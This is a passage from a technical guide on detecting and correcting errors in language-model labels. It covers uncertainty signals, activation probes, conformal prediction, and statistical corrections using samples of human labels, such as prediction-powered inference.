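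Other rejections were mistakes. Haiku rejected valid codes for negated phrases such as "no vomiting". In this dataset, a code records that the text mentions vomiting, whether or not the patient vomited, but Haiku was apparently checking whether the patient had the symptom. It also objected to coding "VII" as the facial nerve because "VII" refers to a cranial nerve, but the facial nerve is the seventh cranial nerve. Born and colleagues do not report how many rejections were mistaken.

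Yu's system automatically collects new pairs of clinical phrases and codes, and accepts a pair only if it passes checks on format, evidence, negation, timing and conflicts with other codes. In a manual audit of 200 accepted pairs, 82% were correct, so nearly one in five was wrong despite passing all five checks.

False alarms matter most when unsupported labels are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 labels are unsupported, and a checker correctly judges 90% of each kind. It rejects 45 unsupported labels and 95 supported ones, so about two thirds of its rejections are mistakes. Deleting all the rejected labels would reduce the unsupported share from 5% to 0.6%, but it could also remove rare, correct cases, as deletion can in training data. It is better to send the rejected labels to a person or label those items again.

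### Errors that pass the checks

An accurate quotation can be irrelevant. *Padding to k* (2026) shows that models pad a list when the format requires a minimum number of entries, mostly with real text from the document. In one example, Qwen3.5-9B was given an email containing a single request, and it also listed a sentence in which the sender acknowledged that the figures would be a guess. An exact search accepts that sentence because it appears in the email. An entailment test should reject it, but only if the developer has defined what counts as a request.

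A wrong label can pass both checks when the quotation leaves out a negation. If a radiology report states "no evidence of dissection" and the model quotes "evidence of dissection", the quotation appears in the report word for word, and on its own it supports the label. Expanding every quotation to the full sentence before the entailment test fixes this example. It doesn't help when a record lists "stroke at 61" under the heading "Father", or when a later note rules out the first day's diagnosis. Catching those errors would require checking the label against the whole record, which is almost the same task as assigning it.

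Some labels are wrong because they break a rule that isn't in the source text. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a patient with a displaced spinal disc and difficulty walking. The record supports a code for each, but coding rules forbid a code for the walking difficulty when the disc problem fully explains it. Models also coded conditions that a doctor only suspected, which outpatient rules discourage. A developer can program known rules like these as separate checks.

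### Rationales that did not produce the label

Checking a label against the permitted list and the source text does not show why the model chose it. Suppose a bank's model labels a loan applicant high risk and quotes a missed payment. The quotation is accurate and supports the label, but the model may have responded to the applicant's postcode. A rationale like this is faithful to the document, but researchers also use "faithful" to mean that a rationale reflects what influenced the output, and this one may not.

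Asking a model for its rationale before its label doesn't guarantee that the rationale will influence the label. *AbstentionBench* reports reasoning models expressing doubt and then answering anyway.

A developer can test what influenced a label by changing the input and running the model again. Deleting the missed payment shows whether the label depended on it. If the label stays the same, that entry wasn't necessary for the label, although other entries in the file may justify it. If changing only the postcode changes the label, the rationale left out the postcode's influence. Each version needs several runs because a model's output can vary on the same input.

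When a rationale is unfaithful, an applicant who appeals may prove that the payment was on time and still get the same label.

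## Using a model's uncertainty to withhold or refer a label

If each label comes with a score that tends to be lower when the label is wrong, a pipeline can keep the labels with high scores and withhold the others, or refer those cases to a person. Some of these scores require access to the model's internals, and some suit long answers better than one-word labels. A later section covers how well people review the referred cases.

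### Confidence from a single answer

The most direct signal is the probability the model gave the label when writing it. For long answers, developers summarise the probabilities of all the tokens. In *Detecting Hallucinations in LLM Responses Using Token-Level Log-Probability Signals*, Eliseev and Maksimova (2026) feed a detector their mean, median, minimum, maximum, spread and entropy, plus the share of very unlikely tokens. Most of these measures are useless for a one-token label, because the mean, median, minimum and maximum are the same number, the spread is zero, and the entropy formula divides by log 1, which is zero.

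Token probabilities are also harder to interpret for models that reason before they answer. Once the written reasoning reaches a label, the model is almost certain to output that label, so its probability is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Many providers don't supply token probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, got no usable probabilities from any of the 19 language models they tested.

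The alternative is to ask the model for its confidence, usually as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the number is generated in the same way as the rest of the model's text, and it may not track the model's accuracy. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, a model recommended which medicines patients could stop taking. Its stated confidence was never below 54%, even when it was wrong, and withholding its least confident recommendations helped only marginally.

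### Agreement across repeated runs

A developer can also run the same prompt several times, with some randomness in how the model chooses its words, and count how often the most common answer appears. If seven of ten runs give "high risk", the agreement is 0.7. At a temperature of zero, the runs may all be identical, in which case agreement no longer indicates how uncertain the model is.

For free text, this count fails when the same answer appears in different words. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, measures the spread over meanings instead:

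1. Collect several answers to the same prompt.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the share of answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy of those shares, as entropy filtering does for the probabilities of labels.

Suppose a model extracts a contract's value ten times. Eight answers mean $35,000, though some are worded differently, such as "35 thousand dollars", and two mean $34 million. The entropy over these two meanings is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2), or 0.50 with natural logarithms. If all ten answers meant $35,000, the entropy would be zero, even if every answer was worded differently.

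Semantic entropy is more useful for extracted values and rationales than for labels from a fixed list, which have no different wordings to group. For a yes/no label, it ranks cases in the same order as simple agreement does. If ten runs give the same label for ten incompatible reasons, the case deserves a second look, but agreement on the label would not reveal the conflict.

Later work has mostly tried to estimate semantic entropy with less computation or turn it into a decision rule. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes, also from 2024, that estimate semantic entropy without repeated sampling. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses cases with known answers to set a threshold for answering or abstaining.

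### Other models and internal activations

A pipeline can run several models, instead of one model repeatedly, and refer the cases on which they disagree to reviewers. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) does this for historical documents and shows reviewers both conflicting answers so that they don't simply accept a single suggestion.

A probe uses a model's activations, the numbers that it computes at each layer while processing a text. Researchers collect activations for supported and unsupported statements and train a small classifier to tell them apart. If **h** is the list of activations, the simplest kind of probe learns one weight for each number, **w**, and a constant *b*:

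$$P(\text{unsupported}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

A probe requires access to a model's internals, but that model need not be the one that wrote the label. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) pass a document and a statement about it through a second, open model and apply the probe to that model's activations. A developer who labels with a closed model could do the same after rewriting each label as a statement about the document.

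| Signal | What it needs | Value for a one-word label |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | One number, often close to 1 after written reasoning |
| Stated confidence | Text output only | Same as for long answers |
| Agreement across runs | Text output, several runs | Same as for long answers |
| Semantic entropy | Several runs and a way to compare meanings | Little beyond agreement |
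| Disagreement between models | Text output from two or more models | Depends on how different their mistakes are |
| Probe | Activations from an open model, and labelled examples | Needs the label written as a statement, or a probe trained on labels |

### Coverage and selective risk

The simplest rule keeps a label if its score reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases that keep their label, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. In an invented example, a model labels 1,000 cases and gets 140 wrong.

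| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong labels kept | Selective risk | Correct labels withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 140 | 14.0% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 90% | 92 | 10.2% | 52 |
| 0.80 | 70% | 42 | 6.0% | 202 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 12 | 3.0% | 472 |

Each increase in the threshold lowers both coverage and selective risk, but withholds more correct labels for each error removed. A threshold of 0.60 withholds about one correct label per error removed. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 removes 30 more errors but withholds 270 more correct labels, or nine per error. Twelve errors remain even at 0.95.

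The risk falls only because errors are rarer at high scores. If the model were wrong 14% of the time at every score, the strictest threshold would still withhold 600 cases, and 14% of the remaining labels would be wrong.

Leaving withheld cases out of a count or comparison can distort it, because those cases differ from the rest. This happened with Claude Haiku's "Unknown" answers about older Black voters.

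### How reliable stated confidence is now

Ibrahim and Zaki tested models from 2026 on 18 social science labelling tasks, including stance, politeness and emotion, with 7,977 texts in total. They added a line to each prompt asking for a confidence from 0 to 100. They also tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" released in September 2026, which returns a probability for each label on a list instead of writing text.

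To measure calibration, they sorted the labels into 15 bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. With $n_b$ of the *N* labels in bin *b*, the calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

The table gives medians over the 15 tasks that the researchers had not used as pilots.

| Model | Calibration error | Labels with confidence of at least 0.9 | Accuracy of those labels |
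|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

The same confidence threshold therefore gives very different results for different models. With a 90% threshold, a pipeline would keep few of Fable 5.1's labels, and nearly all of those would be correct. It would keep most of GPT-5.6 Luna's labels, but over a third of those would be wrong. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the OpenAI and Gemini models, which ran at a low reasoning setting.

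A low calibration error doesn't make a score useful for sorting cases. A model that was right 61% of the time and always reported 61% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its correct labels from its incorrect ones. One small open decision model had a lower calibration error than Jev, but its scores did a poor job of ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

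Results on one task also don't carry over to another. Ibrahim and Zaki expected Jev's confidence to be least reliable on features of Indian English dialect, but its calibration was unusually good there. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev had at least 90% confidence in 78% of its labels, but only 38% of those were right, about the same as its accuracy on the whole task. A user without human labels for empathy could not have detected this problem from the confidence scores.

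Referral can still save money when the confidence score is imperfect. When the researchers kept Jev's labels with a confidence of at least 0.8 and sent the other texts to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cost was 56% of that of using Gemini alone, and median accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone. Combining Jev with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about a quarter as much as using Haiku alone and was slightly more accurate, because the two models made different mistakes.

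### Conformal prediction

A confidence threshold doesn't tell a user how often the system will be wrong. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from cases with known labels and returns a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate. It works with any score, even a badly calibrated one. With 100 calibration cases and a target error rate of 10%, the procedure is as follows:

1. Have the model give a probability to every label on the list for each of the 100 cases.
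2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability of its true label. A high score means that the model considered the truth unlikely.
3. Sort the scores and take the 91st smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new case, return every label for which 1 minus the probability is no higher than the threshold.

In general, with *N* calibration cases and a target error rate *α*, *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) gives the position of the threshold as

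$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 101 \times 0.9 \rceil = \lceil 90.9 \rceil = 91$$

If the new case comes from the same source as the 100 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it is no higher than the 91st smallest calibration score is therefore at least 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th score would guarantee only 89.1%, which is why the cutoff is the 91st.

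Suppose the 91st score is 0.72. Every label with a probability of at least 28% then goes into the set.

| Case | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk | Set returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 15% | 5% | High |
| B | 45% | 40% | 15% | High, medium |
| C | 36% | 33% | 31% | High, medium, low |

A pipeline can use the label for case A and refer cases B and C to a reviewer. The set of possible labels also gives the reviewer more information than a single label. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), which classified cancers from several kinds of patient data, the set contained the true label in 79.7% of the cases where the top label was wrong.

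The 90% rate applies to all the sets together, so the labels that a pipeline uses automatically can be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose 1,000 cases produce 600 sets with one label and 400 with more, and 100 of the sets omit the true label. Larger sets rarely omit it, so perhaps 90 of those 100 sets have a single label. The selective risk is then 90/600, or 15%. A developer who wants to limit that risk to 10% has to measure it separately.

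The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration samples. For a particular sample of 100 cases, the long-run rate could easily be between about 85% and 95%.

### When the guarantee fails

The counting argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the new case and the calibration cases were equally likely to come in any order. If a bank calibrates on last year's complaints and then launches a new product, the complaints about that product come from a different source, so the assumption fails and the method does not detect the failure.

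The labels used for calibration must also be correct. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, had radiologists judge model-written reports and found that automated judgements were largely unrelated to the radiologists'. If the calibration labels come from another model, calibration guarantees only agreement with that model.

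Even when both conditions hold, the method can do badly for one group without the average showing it. If the sets contain the true label for 92% of 900 patients in a common group but only 72% of the other 100 patients, the overall rate is still 90%.

The same problem appears in real data on heart-disease screening from survey answers. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), prediction sets meant to contain the true label 90% of the time did so for about 94% of women but 86% of men. The rate was 99% for people aged 18–39 and 82% for those over 60, who were at the highest risk.

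Calibrating each group separately restored the 90% rate in every group. But the share of the oldest group's cases that went to a clinician rose from 59% to 71%, and nearly 10% of the sets in the youngest group were empty. Separate calibration also needs enough cases in each group. With a 10% error target and fewer than nine calibration cases, the cutoff falls beyond the end of the list of calibration scores, so the method has to return every label. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease prediction, the repairs didn't work for the rarest groups, which had fewer than 20 calibration patients.

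*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no refinement can extend the guarantee to every individual without further assumptions about the data.

### A system that combines signals

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a system that abstains in two ways. An instruction tells the model to answer "ABSTAIN" when the evidence is insufficient. Separately, a gate blocks the answer if three signals are too weak on average: agreement across three runs (*A*), similarity to the answer when the question is rephrased (*P*), and the share of the answer's content words that appear in the source (*C*). The gate calculates

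$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3}$$

and blocks the answer if *S* is above 0.55. The composite system abstains if either part calls for it.

Hintsanen tested the system on 50 questions, ten of each of five kinds, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, all now obsolete. Hintsanen counted an answer as a hallucination if the model should have abstained.

| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
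|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The gate did worst when two sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini picked one side, and the gate let the answer through in 70% of cases. These answers scored at least 0.67 for agreement, 0.46 for rephrasing and 0.26 for overlap with the source. Even at those minimums, *S* is 0.54, just below the limit. A classifier would face the same problem with a patient's record in which one note lists the patient as a current smoker and another as a lifelong non-smoker.

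Hintsanen concludes that neither the instruction nor the gate is sufficient alone, but the results don't show this for the two better models. With those models, the instruction alone did as well as the composite, which needs about 22 calls to the model per question. Both versions also declined one of the ten answerable questions. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gate improved the result on this test by only one question.

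A further test used 100 questions with no source text, and abstaining was always correct. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 of them with the instruction and on all 100 with the gate. But the third signal is automatically zero without a source, which makes the gate more likely to block an answer, and a program that never answered would also have scored 100%. The gate may be worth using with a model that follows instructions poorly. There is less reason to use it with current models, though *PhantomFill* found that some still invent values when the prompt gives them the option not to answer.

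### Tests of activation probes

In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) used probes to find unsupported words in summaries of hospital stays. They ran each summary through an open model twice, once with the hospital record and once without, and trained a classifier on the differences between the two passes and other internal signals. Medical experts had marked the unsupported passages in 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 written by a language model.

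The table gives average precision across all thresholds. A random score would get about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the model's, equal to the share of unsupported tokens in each set. The alternatives include semantic entropy and seven other methods.

| Model read by the probe | Doctors' summaries: probe | Best alternative | Model's summaries: probe | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
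| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The probe's advantage is large for doctors' summaries but nearly disappears for model-written ones when the probe is applied to the 70B model. Xiao and colleagues suggest that larger models are confident everywhere, or that their method sampled too few of the larger model's layers. The comparison also favours the probe, because it learned from expert annotations of similar summaries, while most of the alternatives were designed for answers a model had just generated.

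The most consistent predictor was how much the record changed the model's predictions. A developer with access to token probabilities could apply this idea to a label by running the prompt with and without the document:

$$\log P(\text{label} \mid \text{document}) - \log P(\text{label} \mid \text{no document})$$

If "high risk" has a probability of 70% with the patient's record and 68% without it, the label hardly depends on the record. This change in probability comes closer to measuring whether a label is unsupported than confidence does. But it would also flag some good labels, because a document that confirms the usual label changes that label's probability very little.

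Many published results for probes are too high. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six collections of texts using AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a hallucinated answer higher than a correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In four of the collections, the prompt contained both the correct and the false answer. On one of these, a simple comparison of the wording scored 0.98 without using a language model's internals.

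The results were much less impressive on the two collections of freely generated answers. The best probes reached 0.91 on HaluBench, but its labels came from an automated judge. On RAGTruth, where experts had checked answers against source passages, all the methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use a probe on labels, because RAGTruth is the closest of the six collections to document classification.

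The observer probe from O'Neill and colleagues had an F1 of up to 0.99 on news articles, but an OpenAI model had inserted the false details on request, and counting new words already detected them fairly well. On stories that ended in a logical contradiction, the probe's F1 was 0.75, or 0.84 with a larger observer model.

Simpler methods can also do about as well as a probe. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a probe for medical questions beat agreement across runs by 6 to 11 AUROC points. For the two larger models, though, the probe was no better, or barely better, than asking the model whether its answer was true and using the probability it assigned to "True".

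### Errors that every run repeats

Agreement across runs can detect only errors that vary from run to run. If a model always applies the wrong definition of hate speech, every run gives the same wrong label, and both agreement and semantic entropy indicate complete certainty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that recur under every phrasing. An agreement check that includes rephrased questions can detect the first kind, but not the second.

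On hard questions, models often give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 students, who gave models graduate-level science questions with four options and asked each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs for 77% of the cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. In a smaller test of Claude models, Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6. Most labelling tasks are easier than these questions, and a few of the answer keys may be wrong, so these percentages don't apply directly to labelling.

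Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them for 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before in only 56% of cases. A labelling pipeline can include the same test with little extra work by changing the order of the labels between runs.

Different models can share mistakes too, as they did with the scalp bruises. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked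 the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Shared errors can mislead. Suppose two models each get 10% of yes/no labels wrong, and the pipeline keeps a label only if they agree.

| Overlap of errors | Both right | Both wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 81% | 1% | 82% | 1.2% |
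| Half of each model's errors shared | 85% | 5% | 90% | 5.6% |

With shared errors, the system's selective risk is more than four times as high. But the models agree more often and fewer cases need review, so the system looks better to anyone who monitors only agreement.

Despite this objection, agreement between runs is still useful. In Ding's data, it was positively related to accuracy for every model, and stopping once the runs agreed cut the number of runs by 60% without increasing errors. Agreement is a reasonable way to find cases that need more work, but weak grounds for leaving the rest unchecked.

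Other uncertainty signals can also miss confident errors. *HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations on questions to which the models knew the answer, and found that 9% to 43% of these hallucinations occurred with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. A probe can in principle recognise a confident error, but only if its training examples include such errors.

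Conformal prediction keeps its guarantee when the model makes many confident errors, but its sets may become too large to be useful. Suppose the model gives the true label a probability of only 1% in 12 of the 100 calibration cases. The 91st smallest score is then 0.99, and every later set includes all labels with a probability of at least 1%. If the list of labels is short, nearly every set may include nearly every label. The developer at least learns from the 100 human-labelled cases that the model's confidence scores can't be trusted.

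## Correcting results with a sample of human labels

If people label a sample of the cases, a researcher can estimate how far the model's errors have shifted a total or a comparison and correct the result, without having to find every wrong label. The individual labels stay as they were, so this doesn't help a patient or a grant holder whose own label is wrong.

### Working back from the error rates

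The oldest correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, reverses the formula for the share of cases that a classifier labels positive. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves that formula for the true prevalence:

$$\pi = \frac{\hat\pi + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

The example classifier, with 95% sensitivity and specificity, labels 6.8% of cases positive. The correction gives (0.068 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.018/0.9 = 0.02, which is the true rate of 2%.

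*AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used this formula on a model's labels for Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency. The correction lowered the estimated share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0% and raised that of market commentary only slightly, from 56.0% to 57.1%.

The formula fails if the classifier finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge of AI agents' conversations that flagged no problems in one batch, although it was known to miss most problems. A reported share of zero doesn't show how many it missed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of a related problem with weak classifiers, whose sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1. The formula then divides by a number close to zero, so a small mistake in either rate changes the result greatly.

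### When the error rates are wrong

Even for a good classifier, the correction for a rare category depends heavily on the specificity. The table shows how misjudging the specificity affects the 6.8%.

| Assumed specificity (true value 95%) | Corrected prevalence (true value 2%) |
|---|---|
| 93% | −0.2% |
| 94% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 2.0% |
| 96% | 3.1% |
| 97% | 4.1% |

An error of one percentage point in the specificity moves the estimate by about 1.1 points, more than half the true prevalence. Sensitivity matters much less here, since assuming 85% instead of 95% would give an estimate of 2.25%.

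Researchers estimate these rates from human-labelled cases, and often have too few. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar, and it was right about 91 of the 94 pairs that people had labelled dissimilar. With only three false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. The team included this uncertainty in its confidence intervals by redrawing the error rates at random in each of 10,000 recalculations.

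A small sample can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity for a set of films from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected shares came out below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 human-labelled cases in each of two experimental conditions, and could narrow the corrected difference between the conditions only to a range of −15 to +20 points.

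A large sample of human labels doesn't help if it is unrepresentative of the content being measured. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers platforms that weight posts by how many people view them. If widely viewed posts are harder to label, error rates estimated from a conveniently chosen set of test posts will produce the wrong correction.

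Error rates can also differ between the groups a researcher wants to compare. In Yang and Wang's antibiotic simulation, 50% of treated patients and 30% of the others had a side effect, and one annotator missed 25% of cases in the first group and 1% in the second. The annotator's sensitivity across both groups was 84%. Correcting both groups with that single figure gives shares of 44.6% and 35.4%. The overall prevalence is then correct, at 40%, but the difference between the groups is 9 points instead of 20.

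### Prediction-powered inference

A method from 2023 avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference takes the average of the model's labels over all cases, then adds the average difference between the human and the model label in a random sample. If $\hat Y$ is the model's label and *Y* the human label, each 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \text{average of } \hat Y \text{ over all cases} \;+\; \text{average of } (Y - \hat Y) \text{ in the sample}$$

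Suppose the classifier labels a very large archive and people label 1,000 random cases from it. They mark 23 of these positive, while the model marked 73, so the model's share is 5 percentage points too high in the sample. Subtracting 5 points from the model's 6.8% share in the whole archive gives an estimate of 1.8%. This correction works whatever pattern the errors follow, because the random sample includes each kind of error about as often as the archive does.

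The estimate is correct on average, but it can be less precise than one that ignores the model. The precision depends on how much *Y* − $\hat Y$ varies from case to case. It is −1 for the 4.9% of cases that are false alarms, +1 for the 0.1% that the model misses, and 0 for the rest. Its average is −0.048, so its variance is

$$0.049 + 0.001 - 0.048^2 \approx 0.0477$$

The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is the square root of this variance divided by the number of human labels:

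$$\sqrt{0.0477/1000} \approx 0.0069$$

The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.69 percentage points, assuming the archive is so large that the average over it adds no noise. If the researcher discards the model's labels and reports the human share in the sample, the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 and the standard error is 0.44 points. Using the model's labels makes the estimate less precise because the model makes 50 errors per 1,000 cases, and the number of errors is harder to estimate than the number of positives, which is only 20 per 1,000.

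### Choosing how much weight to give the model

The remedy is to use only part of the model's information. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with a weight *λ*, which can be rearranged as

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat Y}_{\text{all}} - \bar{\hat Y}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

The bars stand for averages. The formula gives the human share alone when *λ* = 0 and the estimate above when *λ* = 1. Its result is correct on average for any fixed *λ*, however biased the model is.

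The rearranged formula makes it easier to see why the model's labels help. In the example, the model flagged 7.3% of the sample but only 6.8% of the archive, so the sample probably contains slightly too many positives. The human share of 2.3% should therefore be lowered, and *λ* determines by how much.

The best *λ* makes the variance of *Y* − *λ*$\hat Y$ as small as possible:

$$\text{Var}(Y - \lambda\hat Y) = \text{Var}(Y) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y,\hat Y) + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(\hat Y)$$

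Setting the derivative with respect to *λ* to zero gives the weight in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026):

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)}{\text{Var}(\hat Y)}$$

Both labels are positive in 1.9% of cases, so the covariance is 0.019 − 0.02 × 0.068 = 0.01764. The variance of the model's label is 0.068 × 0.932 = 0.06338. The best weight is therefore 0.278, and the remaining variance is

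$$0.0196 - \frac{0.01764^2}{0.06338} \approx 0.0147$$

With 1,000 human labels, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.38 points. Without the model, the same precision would take about 1,330 human labels, so using the model saves about 330.

For yes/no labels, the best weight equals precision + NPV − 1, which is also the factor by which wrong labels shrink a difference between labelled groups. A flagged case is positive 28% of the time and an unflagged one 0.1% of the time, so each surplus flagged case in the sample adds about 0.28 surplus positives. In the example, the surplus of flagged cases is 0.5 points, so the 2.3% estimate falls by 0.28 × 0.5 points, to 2.16%.

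The model is much more useful for a common category than for a rare one. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for the same classifier and 1,000 random human labels. The classical correction uses those 1,000 labels to estimate the error rates.

| True prevalence | Human labels alone | Classical correction | Prediction-powered, *λ* = 1 | Prediction-powered, best *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
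| 2% | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.38 (*λ* = 0.28) |
| 20% | 1.26 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.66 (*λ* = 0.81) |

At 20%, adding the model's labels makes an estimate from 1,000 human labels about as precise as one from 3,700 human labels alone. The classical correction is the least precise of the three methods that use the model, but a researcher can in principle reuse the model's error rates for another archive with a different prevalence, provided that those rates are the same there. Prediction-powered inference needs a new sample from each archive.

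*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas and software for calculating in advance how many human labels a study needs. In the example, a standard error of 0.2 points would require 4,900 human labels without the model and about 3,700 with it. If the model's labels carry no information, the study needs 4,900 either way.

### Correcting a regression

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extended the idea to regressions in which the label is the outcome. In their simulation, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect only 40% of the time. Their method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), works as follows:

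1. Choose the documents for people to label at random, recording each document's chance of selection, *s*.
2. Train a small statistical model on the human labels to predict what a person would say, using the language model's label and anything else known about the document. Each document gets its prediction, *g*, from a version that was not trained on that document.
3. Calculate a corrected outcome for every document.
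4. Run the regression on the corrected outcomes.

With *R* = 1 for documents that people labelled and 0 for the others, the corrected outcome is

$$\tilde Y = g + \frac{R}{s}\,(Y - g)$$

Suppose that people label one document in 100, and the model predicts 0.3 for a particular document. If nobody labels it, its corrected outcome is 0.3. If somebody labels it "yes", the corrected outcome is 0.3 + 100 × 0.7 = 70.3. That is far too large for one document, but it also stands in for the 99 similar ones that nobody checked. On average over the random draw, the outcome is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 70.3 = 1, which is the human label. This holds however bad the prediction is, so a bad model makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. In the 2% example, DSL would learn to predict 28% for flagged cases and 0.1% for the rest, and would be as precise as prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

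The method assumes nothing about the language model's errors, but every document must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for human labelling. A researcher who checks only the labels that look doubtful breaks this rule, because the model's confident mistakes can't be corrected. Labelling only last year's documents and applying the correction to this year's also breaks it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* advises balancing the human-labelled subset across categories, which is sensible for testing a classifier. To use that subset for correction as well, the researcher has to record how much more likely documents in the rare categories were to be selected.

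### Choosing which cases people label

Unequal chances of selection can greatly improve precision. In the 2% example, if people label 500 cases that the model flagged and 500 that it didn't, weighting each group by its share of the archive gives a standard error of 0.19 percentage points. That is half the standard error of the best method with a purely random sample, because the flagged cases are the uncertain ones and a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 68 of them. However, the model misses about one positive in every 930 unflagged cases, so a sample of 500 will contain no missed positives 58% of the time, and an ordinary confidence interval would then be too narrow.

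Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, use the language model's stated confidence to choose the cases. Their method, confidence-driven inference, collects human labels in batches and learns from them how the model's errors depend on its confidence. Cases with a larger expected error then get a higher chance of selection. The estimate of a share or an average combines this with the weight *λ*:

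$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\lambda\hat Y_i + \frac{R_i}{s_i}\,(Y_i - \lambda\hat Y_i)\right)$$

For a regression, the same formula applies to the measure of fit that the regression minimises, in place of the labels themselves.

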